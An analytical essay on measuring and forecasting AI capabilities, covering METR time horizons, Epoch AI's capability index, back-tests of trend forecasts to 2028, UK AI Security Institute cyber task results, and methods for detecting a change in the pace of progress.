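Data from outside METR's suite suggest that slopes can change over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

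Drawing a logistic line through the two points for each month gives a rough pair of horizons. (Each range enters at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.)

| Month | Slope per doubling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.69 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.46 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% values are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation, so they are uncertain. But Naam also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes from OpenAI's more detailed data, after adjusting upward for unclear or impossible assignments. He gets nine minutes from similar Google data. He concludes that the METR chart badly overstates what models can do in real research.

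Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon at 80% is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, even though OpenAI's agents in October were using newer models. Much of the difference has to do with the tasks. METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program, and acknowledges that agents do worse on messier work. OpenAI's employees give agents whatever work they need done, and probably give them harder work as the agents improve. Success on tasks of a given length would then rise more slowly than the models' ability. A time horizon therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated kind of task.

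### Longer tasks

METR has been trying for some time to extend its scale to longer tasks. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce an existing program. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. A METR researcher says that MirrorCode was less representative than METR's other tasks, and that models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

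Work that takes a person a week is evidently not always hard for a model. Writing thousands of lines of code takes a person a long time even when no single part is difficult, whereas models write code quickly. If METR added many tasks of this kind to its suite, horizons would jump. METR tries to exclude work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Rebuilding a large program falls somewhere between such a collection and a single coherent task.

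Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. METR's researchers have already spent several years of combined working time on its incomplete set of human times. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, and repeating this for thirty such tasks takes 4,800 hours, or nearly two and a half years for one full-time person, assuming every attempt succeeds. If the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the benchmark tasks have to become ten times as long each year, and the hours needed to time them grow at the same rate.

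Fewer people can complete the longest tasks, so human completion times also become less representative. Most real work that takes more than two days involves other people or earlier decisions, which a self-contained test leaves out. Some METR researchers doubt that the method in its original form will remain worth the expense. They are studying cheaper substitutes, including AI judges that are calibrated on tasks with known human times and estimate how long a new task would take a person.

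On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Summarising press accounts of the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of frontier models is doubling about every 3.6 months. The suite includes much longer tasks than before, but the human completion times for most of them are estimates.

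METR thus again has tasks that the best models fail, but its time scale is less certain. If the people who estimate task times tend to overestimate long tasks by 50%, a horizon of 40 hours is really about 27 hours. METR has few measured times that could reveal such an error.

The suite also contains tasks that call for judgement and have no answer a program could check. In one, models design an evaluation for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff grade the designs. Faisal reports that the staff found none good enough to use, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. These grades can show improvement that task length can't, but they don't fit on the task-length scale. A person might spend a week on such a design and still produce a bad one, so its difficulty has little to do with how long it takes.

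### Cyber tasks and a 32-step network

The UK AI Security Institute applies the task-length method to narrow cybersecurity tasks, each testing one skill. It first estimated that the horizon of frontier models on these tasks was doubling every 8 months (a factor of 2.8 per year), and later revised this to 4.7 months (a factor of 5.9 per year). The institute then reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

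It is harder to establish how far they exceeded them, because strong models pass nearly all such tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take a person eight hours and a model passes 95% of them. With a slope of 0.69, its 50% horizon is 152 hours. If it passes 98%, the horizon is 392 hours. The difference of three percentage points, which could come from a single task, multiplies the estimate by 2.6, and both estimates are far longer than any task the evaluators timed. When a model passes nearly all the tasks, its horizon is best reported as a lower bound, as it would be for a perfect score. A lower bound can be enough to show that a model is above an earlier trend line, but not to calculate a new doubling time.

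The institute also tests models on a much longer task, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Models completed all the steps in 3 of 10 runs at first and in 6 of 10 later. Both figures are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 7% to 65% for the earlier result and 26% to 88% for the later one. If the true success rate had stayed the same, the second set of ten runs would still have had at least three more successes than the first about one time in eight.

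One way to put the network on the task-length scale is to treat it as a single long task. If people need T hours for all 32 steps and the slope is 0.69, a success rate of 30% implies a 50% horizon of 0.43T and a rate of 60% implies 1.5T, a 3.5-fold increase. But repeated attempts at one network still test only one item. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, so a different network with the same human time could give very different results.

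Counting steps also uses the unfinished runs and seems to offer a finer scale, but steps are not separate items. A run that gets stuck at step 12 gives no information about steps 13 to 32, which might all be easy. Steps also differ in length, so raising the average from 10 steps to 15 could represent an hour of human work or a day.

The same two results imply different amounts of improvement under different assumptions. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate on each step to finish 30% of runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. It would then have an even chance of completing 18 steps in the first case and 43 in the second, which is more than the network contains. The improvement would be 2.4-fold, compared with 3.5-fold on the logistic curve.

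Evaluators could make a better conversion if they had human times for each step. They could add up the time a person needs to reach each point and find the point that half of a model's runs get past. If a person needs six hours to reach it, the model gets through six hours of this kind of work half the time. Because each step builds on the ones before it, the sequence would meet METR's requirement that a task should not split into independent pieces. The resulting horizon would still apply to only one network, and it would stop rising once more than half the runs reached the end, as 6 of 10 runs did.

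A network can also be harder to attack without the task taking much longer. The Decoder notes that the institute expected such attacks by Mythos Preview to threaten only weak, unprotected networks at first. Adding defenders to the same 32-step exercise could make it much harder for a model but take a skilled person only a few more hours, and the task-length scale would reflect only those extra hours.

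## Forecasts made beyond the hardest items

Most forecasts made with an ability scale assume both that ability will keep rising along its past trend and that it will still predict success on uncalibrated items. Either assumption can fail without the other. Reasoning models broke the trend in 2024 but could still be placed on the scale. GPT-5.4 also had a position on the scale, but the link between ability and score, drawn through GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, predicted a far higher FrontierMath score than even GPT-5.4 Pro achieved.

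An ability estimate alone can't predict whether a model will pass a new item, because the chance of a pass depends on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, at about 167 on Epoch's index, solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% of the Erdős problems. A forecaster has to estimate an item's difficulty separately, such as from the first few results on it or from how long people take to solve it.

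Forecasts from a single early result span a wide range. Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems, which corresponds to log-odds of −3.5. With Tier 4's slope of 0.235, the benchmark's difficulty is 15 points above Astra's ability, so a model would solve half of the problems after 13 months of progress at 14 points a year. With a slope of 0.4 the wait is seven and a half months, and with 0.1 it is two and a half years. Astra's result fits all three slopes equally well. The calculation also assumes that every conjecture has a proof or disproof that can be found.

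### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues found in their 2025 data that the ability of frontier models was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate hardly depended on which benchmarks they included, with a median of 0.54 across 100 random selections. They extended this linear trend by three years, to about 4.4 units in October 2028, or roughly 192 on Epoch's current index.

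They also tested such a line on past data. Fitted at the start of September 2024, it would have underestimated the following year's models, because every model that set a new high after that was a reasoning model. The team chose this date because it was close to the worst case, and they call the miss slight. The size of the miss depends on the older models in the fit. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. A line through these two reaches 133 by the release of GPT-5, which scored 150. Even if GPT-4 is at the bottom of its interval, the line reaches only 138. Either way, the forecast would have been too low by about a year of progress.

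To say what a model at 4.4 could do, Ho and colleagues fitted a mapping from ability C to METR's 50% time horizon:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, at 2.65, the formula gives 181 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate at the time of 2 hours 17 minutes. For October 2028, the team reports a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, but the formula gives a different result.

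| Ability in October 2028 | Hours | 40-hour weeks | Calendar weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 210 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 4.3 | 1,330 | 33 | 7.9 |
| 4.4 | 1,920 | 48 | 11.4 |
| 4.5 | 2,780 | 70 | 16.6 |

A horizon of 17 weeks matches the ability of 4.5 given in the paper's appendix only if a week has 168 hours. But METR measures working time, so the forecast means about 70 weeks of full-time work, or nearly a year and a half. Someone who reads "17 weeks" as working weeks will underestimate the horizon by a factor of four.

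The formula also magnifies small differences in ability, because each tenth of a unit changes the horizon by about 45%. The first row of the table comes from a fit that includes the sparse data from before 2023, which lowers the trend to 0.42 units a year and makes the horizon 13 times shorter than in the last row. The upper end of the published interval also looks too low, because uncertainty about the rate of progress alone would raise it to about 64 weeks.

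### Checking the mapping on later models

Ho and colleagues tested the mapping by fitting it to a random 60% of the models and predicting the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. However, a random split mostly tests interpolation, since the held-out models lie among the others, whereas the 2028 forecast extrapolates about ten doublings beyond GPT-5.

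Models released after October 2025 provide a harder test. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several of them. The next table compares those estimates with the mapping, using Epoch's September 2026 scores for ability (one of Ho and colleagues' units is about 24 index points).

| Model | Index score | Horizon from the mapping | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
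| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 4.8 hours | 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 5.0 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6.5 hours | 12.0 hours |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 7.9 hours | 5.8 hours |

All five predictions are within a factor of two of the measured horizons, even though METR had since changed its tasks. The mapping is much worse at ranking these models. For example, it puts GPT-5.3 Codex above Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon is twice as long. For Astra, at 167, it predicts a horizon of 42 hours. Press accounts of METR's November results put Astra at about a working week, which is close to the prediction, though most human times in the new suite are estimates.

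The mapping has held up for horizons about 14 times as long as GPT-5's. This test does not check the trend, because it uses abilities that Epoch estimated after the models came out. The October 2028 forecast is another 25 index points above Astra, and METR has hardly any measured human times for tasks of the length it predicts.

Ability could also stop predicting success on new items if developers train their models for the known ones. Ho and colleagues tested for this by fitting abilities separately on two groups of recent benchmarks: nine for which leading developers had published scores and ten for which they had not. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, or a 56% longer horizon under the mapping. The difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out an effect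 of that size.

### Two predictions for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two writers predicted the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview before METR had published one. Their methods gave 16 hours and 87 hours.

Donahue built an ability scale from developers' self-reported benchmark results. He fitted a straight line relating scores on this scale to the logarithm of METR's horizon for 14 models released since September 2024. Opus 4.6 scores 177.0 and Mythos Preview scores 186.6. The line predicts a horizon of 16.4 hours for Mythos Preview. When he left out one model at a time and predicted its horizon from the others, the median error was 9%. He also fitted curves to all 19 models with METR results. For Mythos Preview, a quadratic curve predicted 27 hours and a cubic curve predicted 7.7 hours.

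The other prediction, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, started from Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours. Horizons had been doubling about every three months, and the highest of Anthropic's slope ratios was 4.28. Dividing three months by 4.28 gives a doubling time of 0.7 months. The two months between the models then contain 2.86 doublings:

12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

This method depends heavily on the slope ratio. With Anthropic's lowest ratio, 1.86, it gives 28 hours. The author also read a jump of about 8 points off Anthropic's chart, equal to roughly six months of earlier progress. That would be two doublings, which would give 48 hours.

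The two predictions differ by a factor of 5.3. A factor of 1.3 comes from the starting point, since Donahue's line puts Opus 4.6 at 9 hours instead of the measured 12. The remaining factor of 4 comes from the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which multiplies the horizon by 1.8 on Donahue's line and by 7.2 in the other calculation. If he had started from 12 hours, he would have predicted 22. Mythos Preview would need a score of 213 to reach 87 hours on his line.

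METR's estimate of at least 16 hours is a lower bound, so it fits both. With the slope of 0.69 used earlier, a model with a 16-hour horizon passes half of all 16-hour tasks, and a model with an 87-hour horizon passes 84% of them. METR had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so the two models should differ by fewer than two tasks on average. METR's 95% interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, excludes 87 hours, but its upper end depends on those same five tasks.

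Other evidence favours the lower prediction. A comment under the post quotes METR's 80% horizon for an early version of the model as 3 hours 6 minutes, below the four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces. The 50% horizon would then be 12 hours using the ratio of four between the two horizons at a slope of 0.69, or 32 hours using the ratio of ten in Donahue's data for Opus 4.6. Astra, a newer and stronger model, was given a horizon of about a working week in November, which also makes 87 hours for Mythos Preview hard to believe.

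The post also considered a scenario in which horizons kept doubling every month, so that by the end of 2026 models would manage tasks that take a person more than five years. The author did not think this likely and warned that the numbers were extremely uncertain. Any error in the 87-hour estimate changes the final figure by the same proportion, and an error in the doubling time compounds over seven doublings.

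### A back-test with archived scores

Epoch's index allows a test of the trend alone. In the September 2026 table, o1-mini scores 136.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scores 155.1. A line through these two scores reaches 165.8 on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. Epoch published a score of 167 for Astra, so the line was about one point too low after nine months.

This makes the method look better than it should, because nobody had those scores in December 2025. Epoch re-estimated them after many stronger models had taken the hard benchmarks, and these later results helped determine how difficult the benchmarks were and therefore how able GPT-5.2 Pro was. A forecaster in December would have had a less certain endpoint.

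The table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of the 2024 acceleration is closer to a fair test, because its newest model dates from 17 December 2025. The table does not include GPT-5.2 Pro, and its highest score is 154.0, for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Method | Date of the scores | Prediction for 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Line from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro | September 2026 | 165.8 |
| Line from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 165.7 |
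| Least-squares line through eight record-setting reasoning models | December 2025 | 164.3 |

Forecasts from the archived scores are almost as accurate. A simple 90% prediction interval around the least-squares line runs from about 160 to 168, which includes Astra's 167. But the line through two points depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro's score, whose interval at the time ran from 151.5 to 158.4. Varying the score across that interval changes the prediction from 162 to 173, because extending a line through two points by two thirds of its length multiplies an error in the last point by about 1.7.

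Even this test does not use a fully frozen scale, because Astra's 167 comes from a later version of the index. Epoch probably switched to using each model's best result after the archived table, since the charts AIgazine describes run into 2026. Refits had also moved some scores by more than the back-test's error. Tech Jack Solutions reported 157 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 24 April, but the model's score in September was 154.6. Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* gives a 90% interval of 155 to 161 for GPT-5.5 Pro's early score, and the model's September score of 161.7 is just above that range.

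For a stricter test, a forecaster would have to archive the scores and their intervals, and fix in advance the curve, the rule for choosing models, and the difficulties and slopes of the old benchmarks. But a scale frozen in December 2025 might be unable to measure Astra, because a model that much stronger saturates many of the old benchmarks. Epoch would need to add harder benchmarks through linking models while holding the old values constant, and some of the evidence for the final score would still come from after the forecast. A forecast of the score on one named benchmark avoids this problem, but only until that benchmark is saturated.

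Epoch AI provided a shorter and cleaner test. It fitted a line to reasoning models released up to June 2026, using scores as they stood on 1 September, before Astra came out. The line gave a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra's score fell well inside that interval.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares forecasting methods more systematically. The team fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four data series, predicted the later results up to a year ahead, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For three of the series, including the index and METR's horizons, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Several curves that grow faster than a straight line also did well, so the team could not settle on a precise growth rate. This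 method also relied on hindsight, because the team already knew that reasoning models would appear and start a new trend, which no forecaster knew in early 2024. The test again used recent estimates of the index scores instead of archived ones.

### Detecting a change of pace

A forecaster who can't predict a break in the trend might still notice it early. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data. In their main example, ability rises linearly until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. They test each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and keep only scores between 5% and 95%. They then fit a line with one bend, estimating the bend's date from the data, and count an acceleration as detected if the slope increases by more than a set factor.

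With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Larger accelerations took about as long to detect, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method never missed one, only about 23% of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

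The simulation also has more hard benchmarks than evaluators often do. Benchmark difficulty starts half a unit above ability. If both rise by 0.55 units a year and ability then starts rising twice as fast, models take about 11 months to catch up with the newest benchmarks. Detection within three months therefore happens while many benchmarks are still informative. Anthropic had few benchmarks at Mythos Preview's level when the model arrived, so a real acceleration would have been harder to confirm.

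On real data, the method estimated that ability rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. This is just below the team's threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the best-known acceleration so far. Ho and colleagues note that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar factor, about 1.75, in the same year.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* doubts that this agreement confirms anything. Developers and benchmark builders respond to one another, so the same distortion could appear in both measures. Some of Epoch AI's findings support this objection. It notes that the three series that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can easily train models. WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though its results from before reasoning models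 cover only about a year. The acceleration in programming and mathematics was probably real, but it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Error and distance

The back-tests support trusting extrapolations of a few months. The frontier has stayed close to a straight line since the first reasoning models, and the benchmarks that will measure the next few models often have some results already. The choice of curve also matters little over a few months. For example, an index that rises by 14t points after t years and one that rises by 12t + t² never differ by more than a point during the first two years. They are 1.25 points apart six months later, and 15 points apart after five years. Two years of results could hardly distinguish them, but a forecast for three years after that depends on which is right.

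A longer forecast is also more likely to include another break. Ho and colleagues mention slower growth in computing power and AI systems that speed up AI research as possible causes. The index has had one large break in about three and a half years. If breaks continued at that rate, the chance of one would be 7% within three months and 58% within three years, but a single event is very weak evidence for a rate.

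Even without a break, the error grows with distance. Let x be the distance in index points from the last informative item to the item a forecaster cares about. Let s be the error in the scale at the last informative item, u the relative error in the size of a point beyond it, and v the relative error in the rate of progress. If these errors are independent, the forecast is off by about

√(s² + (u² + v²)x²)

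points of progress. The interval for Claude Fable 5 suggests an s of about 2, and Ho and colleagues' estimate of the trend suggests a v of about 0.1. Results up to the last informative item can't determine u, because a scale can stretch above that item without changing any of their predictions. With a guess of 0.2, the error is 2.3 points at a distance of 5 and 5.9 points at a distance of 25, or about two and five months of progress. Beyond roughly 9 points, errors in u and v matter more than the error in today's scores.

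If u is 0.5 instead, the error at 25 points is about 13 points, or 11 months. Under Ho and colleagues' mapping from ability to hours of work, even the smaller error of 5.9 points changes the horizon by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. That factor doesn't include any error in the mapping itself.

The slope of the hardest benchmark also limits how long evaluators can use today's items to check a forecast. A benchmark with a slope of 0.2 stays informative until a model is about 11 points above its difficulty, a distance the frontier covers in about nine months at its recent pace. If the best model scores 50% on the hardest calibrated benchmark today, evaluators can check a six-month forecast with existing items. A three-year forecast will require new benchmarks, and their builders will probably choose tasks after seeing which ones the models of that time fail.
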